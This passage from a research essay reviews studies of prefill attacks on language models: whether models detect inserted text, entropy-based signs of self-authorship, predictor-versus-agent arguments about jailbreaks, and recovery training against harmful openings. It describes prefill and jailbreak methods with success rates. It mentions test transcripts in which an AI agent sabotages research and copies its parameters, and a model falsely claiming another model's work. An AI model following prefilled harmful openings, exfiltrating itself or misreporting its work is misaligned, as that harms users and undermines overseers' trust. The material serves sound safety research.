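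They had GPT-5 write 1,527 such questions with seven rephrasings each, and kept only those on which the model under test chose the same option all seven times. For Claude Opus 4.5, that left 652. They then inserted text arguing for one option in one of three places: the model's reasoning, the first 25 words or so of its answer, or a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice. In the main comparison, the model under test had written the inserted text itself when told to argue for a given option, so the style wasn't entirely foreign.

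A judge model decided whether the finished reply had moved away from the position in the inserted text. The researchers then asked the model whether all its earlier text was its own, and it had to answer at once, without reasoning. They scored these answers by balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of inserted text flagged} + \text{share of own text claimed}\big)$$

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

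When the inserted reasoning argued against Claude Opus 4.5's preference, the model flagged about 35% of the insertions and never flagged its own text, which gives a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. It resisted 48.6% of the insertions. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing.

### Flagging an opening and following it anyway

Claude Opus 4.5 often did one of these things without the other:

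| Where the inserted text was | Flagged but followed | Resisted but not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

The middle row is the closest to an ordinary prefill. Claude flagged about 35% of these openings. It had followed roughly four-fifths of the ones it flagged, and about the same proportion of the ones it didn't. However, the question came after the reply, so Claude may have recognized that the opening was not its own only when asked to look back, rather than while it was writing.

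Across all models, insertion methods and directions of argument, the average rate at which models detected insertions was almost uncorrelated with the average rate at which they resisted them (r = 0.08). In individual replies, a model can still be more likely to resist an insertion it detects. With inserted reasoning, Claude resisted about two-thirds of the insertions it flagged and under 40% of those it did not flag.

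Even there, resisting the opening may have led the model to detect it, rather than the reverse. A reply that starts by favouring one option and ends by choosing the other contains a visible contradiction. Claude cited this kind of contradiction in half of its explanations for flagging an earlier answer.

### Style affects detection, and content affects resistance

Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument. For Claude Opus 4.5, this multiplied the odds of detection by nearly five but had no clear effect on resistance. Resistance depended most on whether the text argued against the model's preference. On questions where Claude's preference was less consistent, the inserted text swayed it more easily, but Claude was no more or less likely to flag it.

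Much of what these tests measure is sensitivity to odd writing. When the writer of the inserted text had five of Claude's real answers to imitate, detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and from 35% to zero for the start of an answer. The researchers also rewrote the text in absurd styles. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of insertions in pirate dialect, whereas DeepSeek V3 flagged none. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions in capital letters but 96% of those in a cutesy internet style.

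Claude's stated reasons also point to surface features. The researchers could not insert text into its real hidden reasoning, so they put the text in the reply, inside a visible reasoning tag. When Claude flagged this inserted reasoning, it cited an unusual format 97% of the time, mainly the tag. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the result for tampered reasoning may be partly due to the tag.

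The wording of the question matters too. In a comparison of wordings, Claude's balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96% when it could reason before answering, and fell when the question didn't mention a prefill attack. The 35% detection rate is therefore well below what the model can do with help.

Warning Claude in advance that someone might have inserted text raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text was. A predictor that expects more tampering should also give an opening less weight, as in the worked example of the two characters. But the warning told Claude not to let such text influence it, so Claude may have been following an instruction. With the warning, Claude also abandoned its own earlier answers 12% of the time, compared with 1% without it.

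The most relevant test for harmful prefills used a further 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. With inserted reasoning, Claude's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. Claude disowned the inserted text in almost none of the 493 resisting replies that the researchers examined. It objected to the question or treated the text as its own mistake, in one case saying that its first response had overthought the matter. A model can return to its usual answer while still treating the opening as its own, so a late refusal after a harmful prefill isn't evidence that the model detected the prefill.

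### Transcripts of misconduct

Models sometimes disown much longer passages. Wang and colleagues took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent sabotages research, copies its parameters to another machine or does something similarly serious. They cut each transcript partway through and had a model continue as if it had taken those actions itself. When they asked about the earlier messages, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them.

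The test behind this apparently high detection rate had no false-alarm control, so a model that disowned all misconduct, including its own, would score 100%. A control would need transcripts of serious misconduct that Claude had really committed, which are hard to obtain. In a separate test on coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. In about 48% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong, while most models did so in fewer than 10%. The newer models may be more averse to misconduct, or they may be better at recognising when text has been inserted or when they are being tested.

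Models can seem to recognize their own work when they are relying on other cues. On coding tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed a bug, Gemini claimed the work and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." In another case, the testing software had added tags to messages from GPT-5.2. The researchers couldn't see the tags in their transcript viewer, but Claude Opus 4.5 could, and it sometimes cited them as evidence of tampering. Removing the tags changed Claude Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

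To compare models on the same material, the researchers replaced one assistant message in each of 198 existing conversations. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. The original messages came from public datasets, so this tests whether a model can spot a change of author. Style explains that ability more easily than it would explain a model recognising its own writing.

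When the researchers simply asked the models to continue these conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In an earlier post, *Prefill awareness*, some of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues) also found that the ability to notice tampering was inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

### A sign of recognition in the probabilities

A model might process its own text differently without ever reporting it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a difference in how uncertain a model is about its next token. They measured this by entropy:

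$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is about 0.17. It would be zero if the model were certain.

G. and Lindsey report that safety-trained models have three to four times lower entropy on text they generated themselves than on text from elsewhere. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Web text differs from chat in many ways, so it is fairer to compare models answering the same questions. Five safety-trained models each answered 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and then each processed all the answers. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers, which can't be because one model's writing is easier for all of them to predict.

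The effect grew with model size. It was absent in models with about two billion parameters, and at around 70 billion the gap between a model's own answers and other models' answers was 0.1 to 0.4.

The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap on the same answers. By itself this proves little, because the safety-trained version had written the answers, so none of them were the base model's own. A test on OLMo-3 32B is more convincing. Its developers released copies from successive stages of training, and G. and Lindsey tested each copy on text it had generated itself:

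| Stage of training | Entropy on own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| After direct preference optimisation | Lower everywhere |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Lower everywhere, by a wider margin |

The effect appeared before the model received any reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation used off-policy text, so a model can come to treat its own text differently without being trained on that text.

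### Is it more than low surprise?

Surprise seems to be part of the explanation. A token's surprise is $S = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it, and this is also the token's loss in training. When a model samples text from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy. Text from another source will usually contain more tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

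G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed, from $H$ to $H'$. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope $a$ was similar for the base model and the safety-trained model, so surprising tokens made both less certain. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero for the base model, and also for the safety-trained model on web text. For the safety-trained model in the chat format, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers changed the model's hidden states to signal more surprise, its entropy rose, which shows that the signal causally affects entropy.

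"Recognition" may therefore overstate the finding. A model may be more certain on its own text only because the text is what it would have predicted, without representing who wrote it. There is some evidence of a further difference. In chats with the same format, Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states encoded entropy and surprise in almost unrelated directions depending on whether the assistant's messages were its own or another model's. But manipulating most of these directions had little effect on its output, and G. and Lindsey say they don't know how the model determines that a text is its own.

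### What the model was going to say

A model can also compare an opening with what it was about to write. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B eight open-ended requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each. The safety-trained model kept choosing the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied much more. Safety training seems to have made the model settle on a topic before writing its first token.

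The researchers then began the model's replies with a few words, such as "Haggis is", that it had written itself when asked about haggis. After the open-ended request about food, these words usually conflicted with the topic the model had settled on, and its entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher than when the same words followed the request about haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern, probably because the opening narrowed down a topic it hadn't yet chosen. Differences in style can't explain the result, since the model had written the words in both cases.

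G. and Lindsey also tested explicit reports by telling the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its answer, then asking it to answer the question and give a verdict. They replaced what the model had stored from the open-ended request, which it could still read through attention, with what it would have stored from the specific request, and left its answer unchanged. In the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, this swap reduced the probability of the verdict "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight topics, reversing the approach made the model wrongly report that answers it had written freely were prefilled.

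A model keeps no record of which words it chose, but these results suggest that it can partly compensate by comparing its answer with what the request had prepared it to say. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model apparently makes this comparison only when it is about to judge whether the answer was its own.

The explicit report doesn't seem to depend on the surprise signal. When G. and Lindsey swapped only the part along the entropy and surprise directions, the verdict stayed the same. Swapping only the remaining part reproduced the full effect. A model's uncertainty can therefore respond to a foreign opening through one mechanism while its report depends on another, much as detection and resistance were separate in Claude.

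### Simulation and enaction

G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift from simulation to enaction. In simulation, as the simulator account describes it, the Assistant is one character among many. In enaction, the model embodies the character. Its own internal states determine what the character will say, and it treats its words as actions that will become part of its future input. An enacting model should be able to tell when it is the one acting, and might plan its replies more firmly.

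The findings on topic choice and entropy fit this description. The Assistant also seems to be a special case. The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B write text as one of eight characters, then process it as the same character or a different one. Entropy was lower when the two characters matched, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. But the effect isn't confined to the Assistant, since models told to write as pirates also had lower entropy on their own pirate text than on other models' pirate text.

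The experiments show that training makes a model more certain when it continues its own text, and that the model settles on topics early. These findings are narrower than the word "enaction" suggests, and neither shows that the model has goals. Whether they count against the predictor account depends on what a predictor could learn from the same training.

### Does noticing lead to refusal?

Neither study shows that a model refuses a harmful request because it has noticed a prefill. Wang and colleagues' main test used harmless preferences, and G. and Lindsey used ordinary questions. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) came closer by testing ten open-weight models on 1,085 harmful requests.

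The researchers prefilled a compliant opening, let the model finish, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" They also asked this after an ordinary reply to the same request and compared the answers. The table shows how often some of the models said they had meant their reply, on requests where the prefill had changed whether the reply was safe.

| Model | Ordinary reply claimed | Prefilled reply claimed |
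|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.4% | 23.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% |

On average, the ten models claimed 25.3% of the prefilled replies as their own. This doesn't necessarily show that they recognised the rest as foreign, because Llama-3.3-70B disowned nearly as many of its ordinary replies. Qwen3-14B distinguished the two kinds much better, though perhaps only because the prefilled replies were harmful. With harmless, off-topic openings of the same length, the difference almost disappeared for the Qwen models tested but remained for the two Gemma models tested, so the explanation isn't the same for every model. The three largest Qwen models also almost always denied that anyone had tampered with their response, whether or not someone had.

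Nguyen and colleagues then removed a direction associated with refusal from the hidden states of six models. The difference between ordinary and prefilled replies fell to within six percentage points of zero in all six. Removing random directions also narrowed the difference in several models, so the reports don't depend only on the refusal direction. Still, the result suggests that models disown harmful replies largely because of their tendency to refuse. The follow-up question opens a new assistant turn, much as an inserted role marker does, and a model that would refuse at that point may also disown what it has just written.

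The researchers also trained nine models to claim their ordinary replies and disown the prefilled ones, and all the models with eight billion or more parameters got better at this. After the training, prefilling attacks succeeded more often on most models, by as much as 28.6 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B, although we might expect fewer successes if noticing a prefill led to refusal. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the training disturbed the parameters that produce refusals.

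This doesn't rule out that noticing a prefill could help. The training didn't improve the models' answers when the researchers asked about tampering instead of intention, so the models may have learned to answer one question rather than to recognise a prefill. They also answered after the harmful reply was complete, when it was too late to stop.

Kwon and Yang and colleagues got models to refuse after a harmful opening by changing the models' internal states, but they didn't test whether the models registered the opening as foreign. A direct test would keep the request and the harmful opening the same, change only whether the model treats the opening as its own, and count the refusals. G. and Lindsey's method of swapping stored information might make this possible. They suggest that a model's sensitivity to foreign text could be the basis for a defence against prefill attacks, but they haven't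 tested one.

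## Does failure to recover show that models are predictors?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. A predictor continues a compliant opening.
2. An agent opposed to the harm would stop as soon as it could.
3. Safety-trained models mostly continue.

The conclusion is that "predictor" describes these models better than "agent" does. The premises don't entail this, because an agent with no objection to the harm could also satisfy the third premise. The argument is an inference to the better explanation, so its strength depends on how much more likely a predictor is than an agent to continue the prefilled text.

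### What a predictor would do

Whether a predictor continues a harmful opening depends on what its training made likely. Lyu and colleagues trained two copies of one model on the same refusals, but only the copy whose training data placed those refusals after a harmful opening learned to recover reliably. Both copies learned by imitating sample text, so both results fit the view that models are predictors.

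A defender of the argument can reply that the first premise is about the models companies release. Their training data contains very few answers that start to comply and then refuse, so a predictor trained on it should keep complying. This reply saves the premise but weakens the argument, because the same lack of examples is a reason to expect an agent to fail too. To the extent that this lack explains the failure, we don't need to explain it by the difference between predictors and agents.

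### An agent with other priorities

The second premise is about an agent that opposes the harm, but a model might be an agent without opposing it. *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals. The post considers only unambiguous requests, such as those for a nerve agent recipe. It argues that the rule against helping with serious harm is simple, common in the training data and heavily reinforced by safety training. Models seem to know the rule, yet small changes to a request's wording or format still get past it. The post concludes that training taught a narrower rule, which matches the intended one only on requests like those used in training. It calls this inner misalignment, in which a model pursues a different objective from the one its developers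 intended.

The evidence supports the learned narrow rule better than the objective. A spam filter can also learn a rule that fails on unfamiliar messages, and we wouldn't infer that it secretly wants to let spam through. Refusals that generalise badly could come from a predictor, a simulator or an agent.

A model might also be averse to harm but have a stronger tendency to help. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that most jailbreaks based on a misleading prompt exploit this kind of conflict. The prompt emphasises helpfulness over harmlessness, and the model follows whichever norm the wording makes more prominent. A prefill could have a similar effect, because answering is the helpful thing to do once the reply begins with a promise to answer.

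The defender can answer that this would be a very weak aversion. A prefill gives the model no new reason to help with a request that it refuses when it writes its own opening. An agent that drops its objection because its reply began with "Sure" isn't opposed to the harm in the sense that the second premise requires. That seems right, but then the argument counts only against the view that the model is an agent with a firm aversion. The model could still be an agent with weak or conflicting aversions.

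### An agent that is mistaken about its choices

An agent can also do harm because someone has deceived it. One commenter on the LessWrong post mentions *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys an alien planet because he believes the attack is a simulation. His actions don't show that he lacks morals. Another commenter similarly argues that when a jailbreak invents circumstances in which helping would be right, the Assistant is gullible, but its moral decision would be reasonable if the story were true.

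A prefill contains no such story. The request stays the same, and the model's hidden states still encode that the request is harmful. The prefilled opening is misleading mainly about who chose it. Defending the agent account this way requires supposing that an agent can be wrong about its own past choices and then act on the mistake.

People do sometimes make this mistake. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

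Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even counting swaps they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed more often, but even when the paired faces also looked quite different, they noticed at once in no more than 27% of trials. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

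Most participants had no trouble giving reasons. Independent raters found that the explanations of swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so the original choice still affected their answers. The British Psychological Society reports Johansson as saying that the later interviews confirmed that participants really had failed to notice the swap. This is evidence against the idea that they noticed but were too embarrassed to say so.

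These participants were agents with their own preferences, and most accepted and justified a choice they hadn't made. So we can't assume that every agent would notice a substituted choice and return to its own.

The analogy with prefilling has limits. Choosing the more attractive of two strangers has low stakes, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would defend a choice they found abhorrent. The participants also only had to explain a finished choice, whereas a prefilled model has yet to write most of the harmful answer. Someone in that position could notice the harm and stop, even if they believed the opening was their own. The participants also had to compare the photograph with their memory of a face, while the model still has both the request and the opening in its context.

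The defender can therefore limit the second premise to agents that strongly oppose the harm, have access to the evidence of it and can still prevent it. Choice blindness gives little reason to doubt this narrower premise.

Millière offers some support for this view. He argues that people resist manipulation much better than language models do, because they can step back and ask which of two conflicting norms matters more. He accepts that people still fall for manipulation, especially under time pressure or when they have too much to think about, but adds that AI systems don't face the same constraints of time and attention.

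That last point is less convincing for prefilled models. If a prefill skips the model's written reasoning, the model has only a fixed amount of computation before each new token, which is more like a snap judgment than deliberation. An agent that would stop after thinking might not be able to stop at once, and the second premise is only that it would stop as soon as it could.

### Models don't always continue

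How often models continue depends on the model and the opening. The short affirmative opening almost eliminated refusals in Kwon's smallest models, but Phi-3-medium, a model with 14 billion parameters, still refused 15% of harmful requests when given the same opening. Across six affirmative openings, refusal rates ranged from 0% to 37%, although most were 7% or lower.

The high success rates in the survey by Struppek and colleagues don't show directly how often a model continues. Their best single type of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for several other large models, including DeepSeek-R1. But they tried five versions of each opening and counted a request as a success if any version worked. If each version had the same independent chance $p$ of working, the success rate would be

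$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

If the versions succeeded independently, a rate of 74% would require each version to work only 24% of the time, and a rate of 90% would require 37%. The real figures are probably higher, because different versions tend to succeed or fail on the same requests. Still, an attacker can have a high success rate even if the model often doesn't continue. A failed attempt also isn't always a recovery, since the model may have written something harmless or useless without refusing.

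Reasoning also makes a difference, but not consistently. The reasoning models that resisted general-purpose openings better were still vulnerable to openings tailored to them. The figure of over 90% for GPT-OSS comes from attacks that left its reasoning stage empty, so it doesn't show what the model would do after reasoning. Millière gives examples in which DeepSeek R1's reasoning included a safety concern but its answer still contained the harmful content. Those attacks used misleading prompts instead of prefills, but they show that reasoning doesn't always prevent a harmful answer.

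The defender can reply that the third premise is only about what models mostly do. After a firmly compliant opening, many models do continue most of the time, whereas an agent with a settled aversion should almost never do so. This reply is fair, but if continuing is the sign of a predictor and stopping is the sign of an agent, the same model would count as a predictor after one opening and as an agent after another. A simpler account is that several influences affect what the model writes next, and a firm opening usually outweighs the tendency to refuse.

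Struppek and colleagues generally found that larger models did not recover more often than smaller ones in the same family, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family the larger models were easier to attack. This also counts somewhat against a version of the agent account in which larger models have stronger goals, since we might expect stronger goals to make them recover more often. But a supporter of the agent account doesn't have to claim that goals get stronger with size, or that safety training gives larger models a stronger aversion to harm.

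### Continuing without goals

Better evidence for the predictor account comes from base models. They usually stay harmless after the first words of a refusal, and a compliant opening affects them much as it affects safety-trained models. A tendency to continue in the direction already set can therefore explain both why a model sticks to its refusals and why it fails to abandon a harmful answer. A commitment to avoiding harm could explain the refusals, but we would still need another explanation for the failures. The predictor account has the advantage of explaining both with something we already know base models do.

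Supporters of all three accounts can agree that a base model is a predictor, or something very close to one, so its response to an opening is about equally likely on every account. The effect of safety training on this response does bear on the dispute. Kwon found only a small additional effect in the safety-trained model, which suggests that training added little that acts against a harmful opening. But the usual training data gives a model almost no practice at acting against one, so we should expect a small effect whether or not training also gave the model goals.

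### Mechanism and goals

The base-model evidence is about how the model computes its next token, while the agent account claims that the whole system's behaviour serves goals. Both can be true. Every step in a chess program is arithmetic, yet we can often predict its next move by asking what would help it win. Similarly, a system's behaviour could serve goals even if it produced every token by a process we would describe as text continuation.

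Evidence about mechanism can still bear on goals. If a system has a goal, it should tend to find another way to reach it when something blocks the first. A chess program that loses one line of attack looks for another. A prefill makes refusing harder, so a system with the goal of avoiding harm should find some other way to avoid it. If the answer instead follows whatever opening someone supplies, avoiding harm isn't a goal that guides the model's behaviour in those conditions.

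That conclusion is about one goal in one kind of situation. A model might fail to avoid harm after a prefill and still reliably pursue other goals, such as completing the user's task. Continuing the harmful answer would then be evidence of which goals the model has, rather than evidence that it has none.

Another question is what the goals would belong to. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that a language model can produce many characters with different preferences, so asking whether the model itself is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. The commenter thinks some jailbreaks bring in a different character and leave the Assistant's values unchanged. One reply is that what matters is whether the language model as a whole is safe. The two comments are compatible because the first is about what has the goals and the second is about the risk to users.

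The simulator account can also explain a harmful answer without a change of character. *The persona selection model* compares attacks that produce a compliant opening to getting an author drunk so that a character in the story behaves differently. The model is still simulating the Assistant, but badly. The Assistant can therefore have stable goals even though the model sometimes fails to act on them. But if we could attribute every harmful answer to bad simulation, no failure would be evidence against the Assistant having those goals. So the explanation needs independent evidence that the simulation has gone wrong.

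### How much should a failure change our minds?

We can express the strength of the evidence as a ratio of probabilities. If we start with certain odds that a model is a predictor rather than an agent, and then see it continue a harmful opening, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{continues} \mid \text{predictor})}{P(\text{continues} \mid \text{agent})}$$

Suppose a predictor would continue a harmful prefill with probability 0.9. An agent might continue with probability 0.5, given our doubts about whether it opposes the harm and whether training taught it to stop. Seeing the model continue then multiplies the odds that it is a predictor by only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. If we began with even odds, the probability that it is a predictor rises from 50% to 64%.

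These numbers are invented, and the result depends mainly on how confident we are in the second premise:

| Chance that an agent would continue | Change in the odds | Probability of a predictor, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 times | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3 times | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 64% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 times | 53% |

The defects in training are a good reason not to be sure that an agent would stop. Someone who is sure of it can reasonably treat the failure to recover as strong evidence that models are predictors.

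It may seem that we could make up for weak evidence by testing many requests. If every request were independent evidence, ten continuations in a row would multiply the odds by $1.8^{10}$, or about 357. But the requests share a cause. Suppose the figure of 0.5 comes from two equally likely possibilities. Either training equipped the agent to stop partway, and it continues 10% of the time, or training didn't, and it continues 90% of the time. After $n$ continuations in a row, the odds have changed by a factor of

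$$\frac{0.9^n}{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^n + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^n}$$

This is 1.8 after one request and about 1.98 after two, and it never reaches 2. A few requests are enough to show that the model hasn't learned to stop, but testing hundreds more provides almost no evidence about whether it is a predictor or an agent that never learned to stop.

The calculation also leaves out the simulator account. A simulator that treats the opening as evidence of a compliant character should continue about as often as a plain predictor, so a failure to recover isn't evidence for one over the other.

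### Experiments that would tell us more

A more useful experiment would test for a result that is likely on one account and unlikely on another. For example, researchers could compare how often a model recovers from harmful openings and from harmless ones that it is about equally unlikely to write, such as a recommendation it would never normally make. If the model recovered much more often from the harmful openings, its recovery would depend on the harm and not only on how unlikely the opening was.

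Results from Claude Opus 4.5 already hint at this, since it resisted inserted reasoning far more often on questions about ethics and character than on everyday preferences. But a predictor that assigned higher probability to the Assistant's usual ethical answers could show the same difference. To rule this out, researchers would need to choose harmless questions on which the model's usual answers are as firm as its ethical ones.

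Researchers could also keep the opening the same and test some answers that would naturally reach the harmful detail early and others that would reach it only after a long introduction. An agent opposed to the harm should stop before that detail wherever it comes, while a predictor with no special sensitivity to harm should more often stop where writers usually change direction, such as at the end of a paragraph.

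Researchers could also check whether the harmful answers are correct. An agent that had trouble breaking off could still prevent harm by making the rest of its answer useless. There would be reason to suspect this strategy if prefilled answers contained far more errors on harmful requests than on harmless questions of similar difficulty. The comparison would have to use facts that the model gets right in harmless contexts, because errors could otherwise arise from a developer removing dangerous material from the training data. Struppek and colleagues provide half of this comparison, having tested how prefills affect accuracy on harmless problems.

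A simulator playing a character that opposes harm could pass all these tests, so researchers would also need to measure whether the opening had changed the character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's hidden states that tracks how close the model is to its default Assistant persona. Movement away from the Assistant along this direction predicted harmful or bizarre behaviour. Keeping the hidden states within a fixed region made models more stable, including against jailbreaks that use a different persona. The results suggest that training moves a model towards the Assistant but only weakly keeps it there.

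Researchers could make the same measurement after a prefill. If the hidden states moved away from the Assistant as the harmful answer went on, and keeping them in place restored refusals, that would support the simulator account's explanation that the opening changes the character. If the hidden states stayed near the Assistant during the harmful answer, a change of character would be less likely, and a plain predictor or an agent with a weak aversion would fit the result better.

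## How are models trained to change course in mid-response?

Ordinary safety data contain almost no examples of responses that begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. The simplest remedy is to add some, as Qi and colleagues did in 2024 with what they call safety recovery examples. Several later methods use the same approach or try to fix its weaknesses.

### Recovery examples

Each example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Qi and colleagues cut off the harmful answer after $k$ tokens and add the refusal with no transition, so the refusal starts in the middle of a step.

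Training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term is the loss on the refusal, given the request and the harmful opening. The second is the loss on replies $y'$ to harmless instructions $x'$. The chat model wrote those replies before this training, so the second term encourages it to keep answering harmless instructions the same way.

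Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, $k$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Refusals that follow a harmful opening therefore have only about a tenth of the weight in the objective.

The first term leaves out the loss on the harmful opening itself. If that loss were included, a model that learned the examples perfectly would often continue the harmful text. Only one in a hundred openings stops after its first token, so the model would refuse there 1% of the time and otherwise carry on, writing about 50 harmful tokens on average before refusing. When the loss covers only the refusal, the model is trained only to start a refusal after a harmful opening, so a perfect learner would refuse at once.

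Meta has not published the full training process for Llama-2-7B chat, so Qi and colleagues could not add recovery examples to the original safety training. Instead, they fine-tuned the finished model on 256 examples, each consisting of a request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The table shows attack success rates before and after this fine-tuning.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
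| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The last four rows cover attacks that don't use a prefill. When an attack varies the sampling settings, the model writes every word of the reply, so the improvement there suggests that it also got better at avoiding or abandoning its own harmful openings. But half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, which may have made the model more likely to refuse from the first word. Lyu and colleagues' experiment with two copies of Llama-2 showed that extra refusals of this kind do little against prefilling, though they might still explain part of the improvement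 against the other attacks.

The retrained model also kept more of its safety when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it again on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its refusals.

The measured loss of ability was small. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The recipe also works on a newer model. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same settings. The attack success rate fell from 81.5% to 0.6% with 10 prefilled tokens, and from 68.5% to 0.6% with 40. The retrained model is one component of their larger defence, which passes some requests to other components. The full system did slightly worse against prefills, with attacks succeeding 3.3% to 5.5% of the time.

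### Longer openings and new subjects

Both studies tested openings of at most 40 tokens, though the training examples had openings of up to 100, so the results don't show whether a model can recover from an opening longer than any it trained on.

Lyu and colleagues trained three chat models on recovery examples whose harmful openings were always 50 tokens long, then tested them with shorter and longer openings. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI.

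| Model | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 4.2% | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% |

Models recovered well from openings shorter than those they were trained on, but less well from longer ones. For Llama-3.1, the attack's success rate rose about fivefold between 50 and 75 tokens. Much of the benefit still remained at 100 tokens, twice the trained length, where the copy of Llama-2 trained on plain refusals failed 84.3% of the time. These rates again come from a keyword rule, so they count as failures any replies that became harmless without refusing.

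Varying the length of the openings in training might help, but Lyu and colleagues leave that for future work. Their longest openings are far shorter than the 500-token openings other researchers used to test whether a new role marker could bring back a refusal.

The evidence that models can also recover on new subjects is encouraging but limited. Lyu and colleagues tested the models on benchmarks that contain none of the 256 training requests, so the models didn't just memorise which requests to refuse. But the training and test requests may cover the same kinds of harm. A stricter test would leave one kind, such as fraud, out of the recovery examples and then measure recovery on it.

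### Training on the hardest cases

A model that has learned to recover from harmful openings can still fail to recover from harmful text later in a reply. Lyu and colleagues therefore extended recovery training to the rest of the reply. In their method, called adversarial safety alignment, they look for the situations in which the current model is least likely to recover and train it on those.

For each harmful request, they create 32 partial replies. Each consists of a refusal cut off at a random point, followed by the same 50-token passage from a harmful answer. They then score each partial reply $s$ by

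$$\Phi(s) = H(s) - R(s)$$

Here $H(s)$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the next part of the harmful answer. $R(s)$ is the highest such average among four stock refusal phrases. A high score means the model is much more inclined to continue the harmful answer than to refuse.

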